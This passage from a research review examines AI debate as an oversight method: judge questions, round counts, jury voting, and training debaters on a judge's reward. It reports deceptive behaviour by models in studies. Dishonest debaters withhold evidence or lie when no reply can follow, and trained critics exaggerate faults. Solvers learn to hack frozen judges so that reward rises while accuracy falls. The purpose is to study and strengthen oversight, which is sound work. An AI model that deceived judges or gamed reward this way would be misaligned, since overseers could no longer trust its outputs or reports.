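These tactics can take a lot of effort and still fail. In the debate about why the spy Pashkov sold arms to some Cubans, the judge reached 99% confidence in the correct answer after three rounds. In a separate consultancy on the same question, the consultant had to argue that Pashkov wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. That session's judge read 11 speeches, asked what a dishonest debater would quote in support of the other answer, and later asked for the first and last 500 characters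 of the story.

The first of these requests was well aimed, but the consultant answered it by mentioning the Cubans' arrest and stopped quoting just before the line in which they complain that "a fat little Russian" framed them. The judge finally gave the wrong answer a probability of 60%, while noting that the consultant might be hiding evidence. In the debate, the honest debater quoted the line about the Russian in the opening statement, before the judge had asked for anything.

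Questions also achieve little if the debaters have nothing new to offer. When GPT-4 debated the Pashkov question, the judge asked both sides to respond to each other, quote examples and summarise the plot, but both debaters repeated the same quotation in each of the first four rounds.

### Taking the questions away

In Khan's interactive debates, the human judge could comment after the first and second of the three rounds but could not end the debate early. These judges had the same accuracy as judges who only read finished transcripts. Each group gave roughly 240 verdicts, so their true accuracies could differ by up to about six percentage points in either direction.

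In static consultancies, GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant and a person then read the transcript. Human questioners did not do significantly better than the model. Both versions included questions, so the consultancy results do not show what happens without them.

The team also replaced the human questioner in debates with GPT-4-Turbo and ran 400 questions. Several models then judged the transcripts, and all were less accurate than they had been on static debates. Since they all did worse on the same transcripts, the problem was probably in the questions or the replies rather than in how one particular model read the transcripts.

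The result for human judges surprised the researchers, because asking questions should let judges direct a debate towards whatever they are most unsure about. The table lists some possible explanations and how an experimenter could tell them apart.

| Possible explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The opposing debater already raises the points a judge would ask about | Questions help in consultancy but not in debate |
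| Debaters can't find better evidence when asked for it | Questions become more useful as debaters improve |
| Questions show the dishonest debater what the judge wants to hear | Accuracy rises if the dishonest debater cannot see the judge's comments |
| Models ask poor questions, which use up the debaters' limited space | Human questions remove the loss of accuracy in model-judged debates |
| Two chances to comment are too few | Questions help in longer debates |

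Khan's experiment gives some support to the idea that debaters lacked better evidence. In most wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had chosen quotations poorly, but only 5% involved an unanswered question from the judge. Only about half the debates included questions, so the share of wrong verdicts in those debates may have been nearer 10%. Debaters usually answered the judge's questions, but their answers did not contain the decisive passage.

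The idea that an opponent makes questions unnecessary fits the two Pashkov sessions and a later experiment by Carro and colleagues. In the later experiment, human participants who could only read a debate became more accurate, while those who could question a consultant did not. This shows that people can benefit from a debate without asking anything. It does not show that questions are useless in consultancy, because every consultancy in the experiment allowed them.

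Other recent work adds little support for questioning. In 2026, Elasky and colleagues let a judge question the debaters in preliminary experiments with Qwen3.5-122B, found no significant effect on accuracy, and dropped the feature. Debate worked well in the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, where judges could ask questions, but the experiment had no static version for comparison, so the contribution of the questions is unknown.

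Questions may be more useful outside experiments. Michael's judges only had to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. A real user may ask something ambiguous, and the debaters would then need to find out what the user meant. Michael's team warns that a debater could use this to persuade the user to accept a framing of the question that leads to an answer against the user's interests.

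### How many rounds a judge needs

When judges chose the length, debates between people were the shortest sessions and the most informative.

| Setting, Michael and colleagues | Average rounds | Characters per round | Information gained per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 2.7 | 1,319 | 0.09 bits |
| Consultancy with a person | 4.0 | 1,004 | 0.01 bits |
| Debate between GPT-4 debaters | 3.8 | 1,188 | 0.00 bits |
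| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 4.2 | 926 | 0.01 bits |

A judge who moves from 50% to 100% on the correct answer gains one bit. A gain of 0.09 bits equals a move from 50% to about 53%. The averages are this low because judges who moved confidently towards the wrong answer lost information.

Michael's team describes debates as 68% of the length of consultancies, a figure based on the number of rounds. Each round of debate contained more text, so the difference in the amount of reading was smaller. Multiplying the average number of rounds by the average length of a round gives about 3,600 characters for a debate and 4,000 for a consultancy.

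These figures don't measure how many rounds a judge needs. Judges stop when they feel ready, so a debate may have run long because the question was hard. To measure the effect of length, an experimenter has to fix the number of rounds in advance.

Khan's team ran debates and consultancies of up to six rounds with model judges. GPT-4-Turbo was about as accurate in long debates as in short ones, while GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round. The best results for debate came after one or two rounds. The team still used three in its main experiments, so that debaters could criticise each other in the second round and defend themselves in the third.

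In consultancy, the judge's overall accuracy rose with more rounds. Honest and dishonest consultants both became less persuasive, so the drop must have been larger for the dishonest ones. The team suspects that repeated questions made the judge less inclined to agree with the consultant.

The reason long debates hurt weak judges is less clear. Khan's team suggests that GPT-3.5-Turbo could not deliberate over a longer exchange, and that the incorrect debater might become more persuasive over time. However, when GPT-4-Turbo rated individual drafts in the same study, it found the incorrect debater's arguments less convincing in later rounds and the correct debater's more convincing. But it rated each draft against a stock reply in which the opponent only insisted on being right, whereas the judges read real replies. A draft that looks weak beside the stock reply may still do well against an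 honest debater who keeps repeating old quotations.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues cut both protocols from three turns to one and found no significant change in accuracy. A judge in a one-turn consultancy cannot ask questions, so this result is also evidence against the value of questions, at least for the models they tested. They suspect that the opening statements are enough to settle QuALITY questions, so a rebuttal would add little. Elasky and colleagues also found that, in coding and logic problems, nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening position and removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference.

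Extra turns did help in a 2026 experiment in which Kenton and colleagues trained the debaters. They compared one speech, a speech with an opponent's reply, and a speech and reply followed by the first speaker's answer. They weakened the judge model so that it would have to rely on the debate. Its verdicts stayed most accurate during training with three speeches and least accurate with one, and the trained models' accuracy on test problems followed the same order. Preliminary experiments with the usual, stronger judge had shown no advantage for a third speech.

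This is the reverse of Khan's result, in which long debates hurt the weaker judge most. Training may explain the difference. Prompted debaters often waste later rounds, while trained ones can learn to use them to challenge an opponent's claims, as Kenton's team had suggested in 2024. Another possible cause is that the tasks, mathematics and reading comprehension, were very different.

Human judges might want longer debates even if models do not need them. In Khan's survey, seven of the 16 judges who replied said more than three rounds would be useful, and none said they usually decided after the first.

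### The threat of a reply

Michael and colleagues give another reason for not fixing the length of a debate in advance. Debaters who know which speech is the last can lie in it without fear of an answer, but every lie carries some risk if the judge can always ask for another round. The team therefore recommends that debaters always have to argue as though their opponent may reply.

An invented example shows how strong this threat has to be. Suppose a dishonest debater has a 30% chance of winning without a certain lie. The lie raises that to 50% if the debate ends at once, but lowers it to 10% if the opponent gets to expose it. If the judge continues with probability c, the debater's chance of winning with the lie is:

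0.5 × (1 − c) + 0.1 × c = 0.5 − 0.4c

This is more than 30% whenever c is below one half. In a final round, c is zero, so lying is the better strategy. Judges in Michael's debates between people continued after about 63% of rounds, which would be enough to deter this lie. But a judge is more likely to stop after hearing something convincing, so the chance of another round does least to deter the most persuasive lies.

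Michael's team uses this argument to help explain why their debates succeeded when those of Alicia Parrish and colleagues had failed in 2022. Parrish's debates lasted one or two turns, so debaters faced at most one refutation and never had to keep defending their claims until the judge had no more doubts. Judges also could not question them. But Parrish's judges could skim the story too, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences explains the results.

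Later results suggest that the judge's access to the story mattered more than the length of the debate. Ansh Radhakrishnan's one-turn debates helped a model judge that could not see the text, and human judges did well in Khan's debates, although nobody could answer the third-round speeches. Debate can therefore work on these questions without an open-ended format.

There is also little sign of last-minute lying in Khan's data, since the incorrect debater's drafts became less convincing as the end approached. But this is a weak test, because the debaters were following prompts and had never been rewarded for winning, so they had no chance to learn that a final lie goes unanswered. A proper test would be to train some debaters with a fixed final round and others with an unpredictable one, then compare the number of false claims in their last speeches.

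### Stopping too soon

Judges who control the length of a debate sometimes end it too early. In Michael's debates between people, 25% of the wrong verdicts came after a single round, before either debater had answered the other. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and ended the debate in the same turn, so neither debater could respond to the judge's new reasoning. In consultancies, the equivalent figures were 8% and 4%.

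There were so few wrong verdicts that the percentages for debate represent about six and two debates. If the judges had been right in all eight, accuracy would have risen by about five points. Stopping early probably reduced accuracy by less than that, because another round would not have corrected every mistake. The team also doesn't report how many judges stopped after one round and were right. If most who stopped then were right, stopping early may often have been sensible.

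Michael and colleagues propose requiring at least one more round after the opening statements and after any change of mind, or increasing the reward for a correct verdict. The judge in the Pashkov debate acted as the first rule would require, continuing for one more round after changing sides and giving the correct answer 60%, and then reached 99%. The rule would also strengthen the threat of a reply where it is weakest, because the opposing debater could always answer a lie that changed the judge's mind. It would need a limit on the number of rounds, since a judge who kept changing sides could never stop. Nobody has yet compared judges who follow these rules with judges who don't.

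Researchers have tested automatic stopping rules mainly in a different kind of debate, where several models propose answers, criticise one another and try to agree. In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), a model scores how closely the participants agree after each round, and a statistical test determines whether to stop. The rule saves computation but doesn't improve the answers. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) found that a short fixed limit was about as accurate as stopping rules that adapted to the participants' answers, and used fewer tokens. In *Meta-Moderator* (2026), a model learned both when to stop and how to choose the final answer. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, it scored 67.2%, compared with about 62% when it controlled only the stopping.

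A rule based on agreement would not work when experimenters assign opposite answers to the debaters, because the debaters are never supposed to agree. The rule could instead end the debate once the judge's confidence in one answer reaches, say, 95%. With a well-calibrated judge, about 5% of those verdicts would be wrong. But Michael's judges were overconfident at that level, so the rule would stop some debates when the judge most needed to hear a reply.

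## Combining several judgements

An experimenter can ask several judges and combine their answers instead of trying to improve a single judge. The simplest way is to take the answer that most of them chose. How much this helps depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes.

### Independent and shared mistakes

Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right in 89.6% of cases. If the three judges always give identical answers, the majority is right only 80% of the time.

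Real judges usually fall in between, because some questions mislead nearly everyone. In the last column of the table, each judge is right 95% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest, which also averages 80%.

| Judges voting | Independent mistakes | Identical answers | Some questions mislead most judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 80.0% | 81.5% |
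| 7 | 96.7% | 80.0% | 80.7% |

On the misleading questions, voting makes matters worse. Accuracy there falls from 20% with one judge to 10% with three and 3% with seven.

Human judges make both individual and shared mistakes. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists idiosyncratic assumptions, limited attention and systematic cognitive biases among the sources of human error. Voting can cancel out one judge's lapse of attention, but not a bias that most judges share.

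Researchers measure the overlap with an error correlation, ρ, which is 0 for independent mistakes and 1 for identical ones. A formula in *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, implies that K judges are worth roughly this many independent ones:

effective number of judges = K / (1 + (K − 1) × ρ)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.24 between different judge models, which means seven judges provide about as much evidence as 2.9 independent ones. Repeated votes from one model are far more correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for a Qwen3 judge on one benchmark, so three of its votes provide little more evidence than one. The correlations for a MiniMax judge were 0.66 to 0.71. Neither study involved debates, where the correlations could differ.

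### Repeated votes from one model

Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge debates on 400 questions several times each, at a temperature of 0.8 so that its votes could differ. Taking the majority of three votes raised accuracy by about four percentage points and removed 19% of the errors, but using more than three votes brought no further improvement.

These figures imply that a single vote was wrong about 21% of the time. Three independent votes would have raised accuracy by nearly ten points, so the model must have repeated many of its mistakes.

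In consultancy, extra votes lowered accuracy by up to half a point. Overall, extra votes widened debate's lead over consultancy by about four points. The drop in consultancy could be due to the judge's tendency to believe the consultant. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time with honest consultants and 20% of the time with dishonest ones, for an average of 55%. With a majority vote of three independent judgements, those figures become 97% and 10%, and the average falls to 54%.

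### Pooling human verdicts

In the human experiment by Khan and colleagues, four to eight people judged each of the 47 questions under each protocol. The team later pooled the judges' verdicts using four rules. The table applies these rules to five invented judgements: three for answer A, at 60%, 60% and 65% confidence, and two for answer B, at 80% and 95%.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Result |
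|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident judge decides | 65 | 95 | B |
| Majority vote | 3 votes | 2 votes | A |
| Add up the confidences | 60 + 60 + 65 = 185 | 80 + 95 = 175 | A |
| Square the confidences, then add | 3,600 + 3,600 + 4,225 = 11,425 | 6,400 + 9,025 = 15,425 | B |

Squaring gives a confident minority a better chance of outvoting a hesitant majority. This helps only if confident judges are right more often, as they were in this experiment.

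All four rules improved accuracy under every protocol, and the confidence-weighted rules did best. In debate, they raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%, with six votes giving the highest figure. There were only 47 questions, so the difference between 95% and 98% is one or two questions.

Pooling verdicts also helped human judges of consultancies, though debate remained more accurate. Each judge heard only one side, which the software had chosen at random, so the pooled verdicts on a question could often reflect evidence for both answers.

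Khan and colleagues leave open whether pooling judgements mainly corrects the judges' mistakes or the debaters'. Judges of the same question read separately generated debates, so an honest debater who missed the decisive passage in one debate might have found it in another. Among wrong debate verdicts, poor use of evidence by the honest debater was far more common than inattentive judging, which suggests that new debates could help as much as new judges.

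An experimenter could separate the effect of pooling judges from the effect of pooling debates by having several people judge the same debate and several others each judge a different debate on the same question. If pooling helped the second group more, the extra gain would come from variation between debates. Developers might then do better to generate several debates than to recruit more judges.

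### Human juries

Carro and colleagues (2026) formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate and combined the answers each person had given alone, before any discussion.

| Rule | Groups correct before debate | Groups correct after debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 31 of 72 (43.1%) | 45 of 72 (62.5%) | .028 |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 33 of 72 (45.8%) | 47 of 72 (65.3%) | .028 |

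Weighted voting gave the highest accuracy of any human protocol in the study. The researchers combined three answers both before and after the debate, so the 19-point rise in accuracy between the two does not measure the benefit of voting. Individual accuracy among the same people rose by 13 points. When judges are right about half the time, a vote among three independent judges makes any change in their accuracy about one and a half times as large, which turns 13 points into 19 or 20.

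Comparing the groups with individuals after the debate gives a better measure of the benefit. Across the three experiments that supplied the group members, about 59% of individuals were right after the debate. Majority voting therefore added about four points, which is what three independent judges of that accuracy would gain. Weighting votes by confidence added nearly three more points, but that amounts to only two more groups being right.

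Voting also did not overcome a shared misconception. Weighted voting was right 44.4% of the time after the debate in groups where most members began with a false belief about the general topic, compared with 86.1% where most began with a true one.

Discussion helped people less than voting did. The voting groups drew partly on an experiment in which 127 participants read a debate, answered alone, and then joined an online chat with one to three other judges. A member of the research team used neutral prompts to keep the conversation going for three to ten minutes. Participants were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it, but their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. About 5% switched to the correct answer, and a similar share switched away from it.

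The team also placed 105 people in chats with two language models, without telling them who or what they were talking to. Each model argued for a different answer, so the chat was more like a second debate than a jury discussion. Human accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not statistically significant. The models became less accurate during these discussions, and accuracy fell from 98.8% to 88.4% even among those that the researchers had prompted with a true belief.

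### Panels of language models

For their model panels, Carro and colleagues prompted some judges with a true belief about the topic and the others with a false one, splitting them two against one or four against three. Each debate went to one panel where most judges had been given the true belief and one where most had been given the false belief. Uniform panels contained only copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Diverse panels drew on five models, and each judge also had a demographic persona.

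Some panels only voted. Others discussed the debate for three rounds, and in one version the judges had to agree on an answer. The table gives the panel's accuracy where the judges voted or had to agree, and the judges' average individual accuracy in the other discussions.

| Panel and method | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 uniform, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | – |
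| 7 uniform, majority vote | 52.5% | 56.3% | – |
| 3 uniform, weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% | – |
| 7 uniform, weighted vote | 63.1% | 62.1% | – |
| 3 uniform, forced agreement | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| 3 uniform, free discussion | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| 7 uniform, free discussion | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| 3 diverse, free discussion | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| 7 diverse, free discussion | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

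The team found no significant overall improvement from any of these methods, and enlarging a panel from three judges to seven did not significantly change its final accuracy. The discussion stage raised the accuracy of diverse seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = .006), but about half of this gain only made up for accuracy they had lost during the debate.

Voting helped so little largely because the judges had been assigned beliefs. After the debate, majority votes among three judges were right 95.5% of the time when two had been assigned the true belief and 12.1% when two had been assigned the false one. The experiment is therefore a good test of what happens when most judges share an error, but not of how much voting would help judges without assigned beliefs.

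Forced agreement may have worked better than it appears to, because the researchers counted panels that failed to agree as wrong. These panels made up 4.1% of the total, so the scoring rule could account for most of the five-point drop during discussion.

### When the minority is right

Discussion can improve a panel's verdict if a judge who has noticed something important persuades the rest. In the uniform panels, judges more often gave in to the majority. On three-judge panels that did not have to agree, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the judges had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%.

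Carro and colleagues also compared how often a minority judge gave up a correct answer with how often one gave up an incorrect answer.

| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave way | Incorrect minority judges who switched to the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 uniform | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 uniform | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 diverse | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| 7 diverse | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, correct minorities switched to the majority's answer more often than incorrect minorities did, and in diverse panels the pattern reversed. This difference between panel types was statistically significant only with seven judges. In uniform panels of three, minority judges prompted with true beliefs were more confident than those prompted with false ones, so low confidence doesn't explain the result there.

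The researchers suggest that the incorrect views may have been more persuasive, or that judges may have held more firmly to an assigned false belief than to a true one. If the second explanation is right, the prompts may have caused the pattern, and it may not appear in ordinary panels.

### The case for diverse juries

In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argue on theoretical grounds that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might limit the damage. An argument that exploits a weakness in one judge wins every vote on a jury made up of copies of that judge, but may win only one vote if the jurors have different weaknesses.

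The results from Carro and colleagues fit part of this argument. Uniform panels preserved the majority's error, and adding more copies did not help. The evidence that diversity helps is weaker, because the diverse panels differed from the uniform ones in both models and personas, and were already more accurate before the debate. The team did not test voting among diverse judges, which would be the most direct test of the theory, or train debaters to look for arguments that could fool a whole jury.

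Different models can still make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* tested every possible jury of three from its five best judges on ordinary judging tasks. The best jury scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, and used three times as much computation. Juries whose members discussed their answers never beat their strongest member working alone.

### What extra judgements cost

Pooling judgements from people whose mistakes were fairly independent gave the largest gain, but it took a lot of their time. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgements in over a thousand hours, an average of at least nine minutes each, so six judgements on one question would take nearly an hour. Three votes from a model take far less time but still triple the computation used for judging, for a gain of about four points in debate.

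Asking for more opinions only when the first judge is unsure would reduce the number of judgements needed. In the static debates, human judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right. If an experimenter accepted these and sought five more judgements on each remaining question, the average would be 2.75 judgements per question instead of six. Even if pooling then gave the right answer to every remaining question, overall accuracy could not exceed about 96%, because the confident mistakes would remain.

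## Judges as the source of reward for debaters in training

In most debate experiments, the debaters' skill is fixed and the judge's verdict only measures the result. The original proposal instead rewards debaters for winning, so that over many debates a model learns whatever persuades the judge. This training should make the model more truthful if true arguments persuade best. But if exploiting a weakness in the judge wins more often than arguing truthfully, the model will learn to exploit it, which is called judge hacking.

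### Turning a verdict into a reward

Let C be the probability that the judge gives a debater's answer at the end of the debate. Experimenters have used three rewards based on it:

probability reward = C

log reward = ln(C)

logit reward = ln(C / (1 − C))

The logit reward is the difference between the raw scores a model judge gives the two answers before converting them to probabilities. Radhakrishnan used this reward in the 2023 experiments at Anthropic, at first with a bonus from a separate model of human preferences. Debaters learned much the same without the bonus.

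The table shows each reward at 60% and 95% confidence, and what a debater gains by moving the judge between various levels.

| | Probability | Log | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at 60% | 0.60 | −0.51 | 0.41 |
| Reward at 95% | 0.95 | −0.05 | 2.94 |
| Gain from 60% to 95% | 0.35 | 0.46 | 2.54 |
| Gain from 5% to 40% | 0.35 | 2.08 | 2.54 |
| Gain from 95% to 99% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.65 |

Rewards can be compared only within a column, because a developer can multiply any reward by a constant. Under the log reward, moving the judge from 5% to 40% earns more than four times as much as moving it from 60% to 95%, so training concentrates on improving losing arguments. Under the logit reward, moving the judge from 95% to 99% earns about two thirds as much as moving it from 60% to 95%. Debaters therefore have a strong reason to make a convinced judge even more certain, which is dangerous if the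 judge is overconfident.

Arnesen and colleagues compared all three. Their model wrote two speeches for the same side of a debate and learned to prefer the one that left the judge more confident. The usual version of this method, direct preference optimisation, treats every preference as absolute. The team instead set its strength by the difference in reward:

target preference for speech 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(r1 − r2)))

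Here r1 and r2 are the two rewards, and γ is a constant that the team set to 7 for debate. With the probability reward, two speeches that lead to 95% and 60% confidence give a target of 92%. Two speeches that lead to 65% and 60% give a target of only 59%, so the model learns little from a difference that may be noise.

After one round of training, the log version won 41% of its debates against the probability version, and the logit version won 42%. Against the usual method, which ignores the size of the difference, the log version won 67% and the logit version won 71%. Using the judge's confidence at all therefore mattered more than the choice of formula. These win rates measure how well each version persuaded the judge, so they do not show which reward produces the most accurate verdicts.

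### Do the arguments persuade other judges?

A debater that improves by arguing well should also persuade judges that were not used in its training. Arnesen's team tested this by having GPT-4o, which they had not fine-tuned, judge the debates. The debater's win rates with GPT-4o and with the training judge had a correlation of 0.98 across different stages of training. For consultants, the correlation was 0.51.

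The speeches changed in ways that fit this result. By the end of training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. Consultants quoted 70% less, although that trend was barely significant. In their second speeches, 98% of the quoted material was repeated from their first. The consultants seem to have learned what convinced one particular judge. An unsupported claim looks weaker beside an opponent's quotation, which may be why debaters did not learn the same habits.

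GPT-4o and the training judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, came from the same developer and may share weaknesses. A high correlation between their judgments therefore does more to rule out quirks of the fine-tuned judge than to rule out weaknesses common to language models.

### Why a fixed judge gets worse

Even when a judge's weights are frozen, the arguments it reads change as the debaters train. Each time the judge accepts a bad argument, training makes similar arguments more common. The judge's accuracy at the start is an average over the untrained debaters' arguments, so it may not hold for the arguments they write after training.

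Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this without debate by training small models on school mathematics problems with a frozen judge's approval as the only reward. The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on new problems over 150 training steps.

| Source of reward | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B judge | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
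| Llama 3.2 3B judge | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% |
| Qwen2.5 3B judge | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B judge | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Answer key | – | 61% → 65% |

All four judges approved more answers as training went on, but none of them made the model more accurate. Even the 7B judge, which at first accepted 22% of the model's wrong answers, accepted 54% late in training. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less badly (a correlation of −0.69). Wang could not cleanly separate the effect of the judge's own ability from the effect of the gap between judge and model.

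Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it. Their 2026 experiments also suggest that models find these flaws readily because a trick that fools the judge may work on every question, while a mathematical skill may help with only a few. When they trained on a fifth of the usual problems, a model rewarded by an answer key generalised much worse to new problems, but a model rewarded by a judge lost less of its reward.

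### Good verdicts and good rewards

An accurate judge can still be a poor source of reward. Suppose one judge makes random mistakes on 30% of solutions. Correct solutions earn an average reward of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.3, so training still favours correct solutions. A second judge is right 95% of the time, so it would score much higher in a test before training, but it always accepts one rare kind of wrong solution. Correct solutions earn an average of 0.95 and this kind earns 1, so a model that discovers it will produce more and more of it.

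Experiments outside debate support this. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found that a judge's accuracy before training did not predict whether a model would exploit it, and that the more accurate of two related judges was exploited more often. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned some judges to reason before scoring and others to score immediately. Both kinds agreed with a stronger reference model to a similar degree. But models trained with the immediate scorers, unlike those trained with the reasoning judges, soon earned rising rewards for answers that the reference model rated lower and lower.

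### Better labels before any training

In their May 2026 experiments on code and logic, Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic improves the labels a judge would supply as rewards. They did not train any model on these labels. The table shows how many problems each model could solve alone and debate's gain in macro-F1 over open consultancy, the baseline without a critic.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Solved by proposer's model | Solved by judge's model | Gain from debate |
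|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

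The pairs that benefited had a critic that was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and a judge that checked the critic's claims. The judge's ability to solve the problems does not explain which pairs benefited, since Gemini 3 Flash solved only one in eight.

Debate mainly helped judges reject wrong solutions. This matters for training because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to repeat it, while failing to reward a correct one only slows learning.

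In the three pairs that benefited, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's. Relying on the critic this closely works while the critic is trying to be right. But a critic rewarded for winning may have other aims, and this experiment did not test the judge with such a critic. When a reader objected that the format was not really adversarial, Elasky and colleagues agreed and said they wanted to test debate under optimisation.

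### Reinforcement learning with a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with a concurrent 2026 experiment that did train debaters on a judge's reward. One model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, learned to play both proposer and critic on competition mathematics problems. The critic was rewarded for persuading the judge that the proposer's solution was wrong. The main judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and a second set of runs used the debaters' own model as judge. The baselines were a proposer rewarded by the judge without a critic, and a proposer rewarded according to an answer key.

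With the weaker judge, the proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every run, and debate finished between the two baselines. But in the longer version of debate, where the critic spoke last, the judge's verdicts became much worse after about 50 training steps. The critic had learned to condemn solutions harshly whether or not they were correct, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. With the stronger judge, the decline was slower and smaller, but debate's accuracy was no longer clearly different from that of the baselines.

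The proposer was able to keep improving even as the judge got worse because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that earn more reward than average. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, it rejects most correct solutions, but the proposer still does best by solving the problem. The danger is that further training could eliminate this difference in acceptance rates.

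The evidence is preliminary because the reported comparison used a single random seed. Kenton's team also points out that the model could already solve most of the problems, and thinks this is why the experimenters limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to work within that limit.

### A steadier judge over a longer run

In August 2026, Kenton's team at Google DeepMind published results from training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The trained model started slightly below this level and soon passed it.

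In the baseline, the judge read a solution, and the judge's average verdict became the reward, r. In debate, a critic from the same model then argued that the solution was wrong and received a reward of 1 − r. The team measured accuracy against an answer key that neither the judge nor the models saw.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge, solution and critique | 74.7% |
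| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key (74.7 − 72.6 out of 77.3 − 72.6). The two-point gain is modest, and the team considers what happened after the peak more important. In the baseline, reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the judge got steadily worse at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. Its written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, although the judge had not changed. With a critic, both the judge's performance and the model's accuracy held up for much longer. Without an answer key, developers could not tell when to stop training, so a method that stays near its peak is far safer than one that declines after it.

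Some of the delay in hacking could be because debate put less pressure on the judge at each step. Debate was unstable at the baseline's learning rate, so the team cut the rate to a quarter, and only half of each debate batch trained the model to solve problems. Running the baseline at the lower rate for longer would show how much of the delay this explains.

The team also changed the judge and the rules of the debate.

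| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Judge gives a short answer without reasoning first | Hacking came sooner, but adding a rebuttal almost restored the accuracy that debate reached with the normal judge |
| Judge picks the better of two solutions, with no critic | Models hacked it faster than the baseline judge |
| Solution written in short numbered steps, with no critic | Lower peak accuracy, followed by a faster decline |
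| No word limit for the critic | Critic won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed |
| Prompt tells the solver to give wrong answers | Training overcame the prompt, and peak accuracy was about the same |

The judge was biased towards long critiques, and debate worked only once the team limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. The team concludes that judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless the rules restrict the players. But a short limit may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

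Even with the limit, critics used emphatic language and exaggerated small faults. Training led to this behaviour whether their prompt asked them to be honest or to attack. Kenton's team can tolerate some of it because developers would keep only the model's first answer and discard the critic. A dishonest critic is harmless in that plan as long as the solver learns to be correct, but it may stop the judge from noticing real mistakes.

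### Does the critic need training too?

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used a substitute for training that takes fewer resources. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. The experimenters then calculated what would happen if the solver always submitted the best of several solutions, or the critic the most damaging of several critiques, according to a weaker judge, with a larger number of drafts to choose from standing in for stronger training.

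Without a critic, choosing among more solutions lowered the judge's accuracy on programming problems and formal proofs but raised it on visual puzzles. Adding a critic recovered most of the lost accuracy. Choosing stronger critiques made almost no further difference, so an ordinary prompted critic seemed to be enough. On the programming problems, letting the judge reason before its verdict helped mainly when there was no critic.

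Kenton's team reached the opposite conclusion about the critic. In their preliminary runs, debate with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline, and they consider it essential to train the critic together with the solver. The results may differ because the two setups put different amounts of optimization pressure on the critic. Arcadia Alignment selected from solutions the model could already write, while reinforcement learning can produce solutions designed to get past a particular critic if that critic stays fixed. Arcadia Alignment's main analysis also used only 28 problems, too few to detect a small benefit.

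### Remedies on the judge's side

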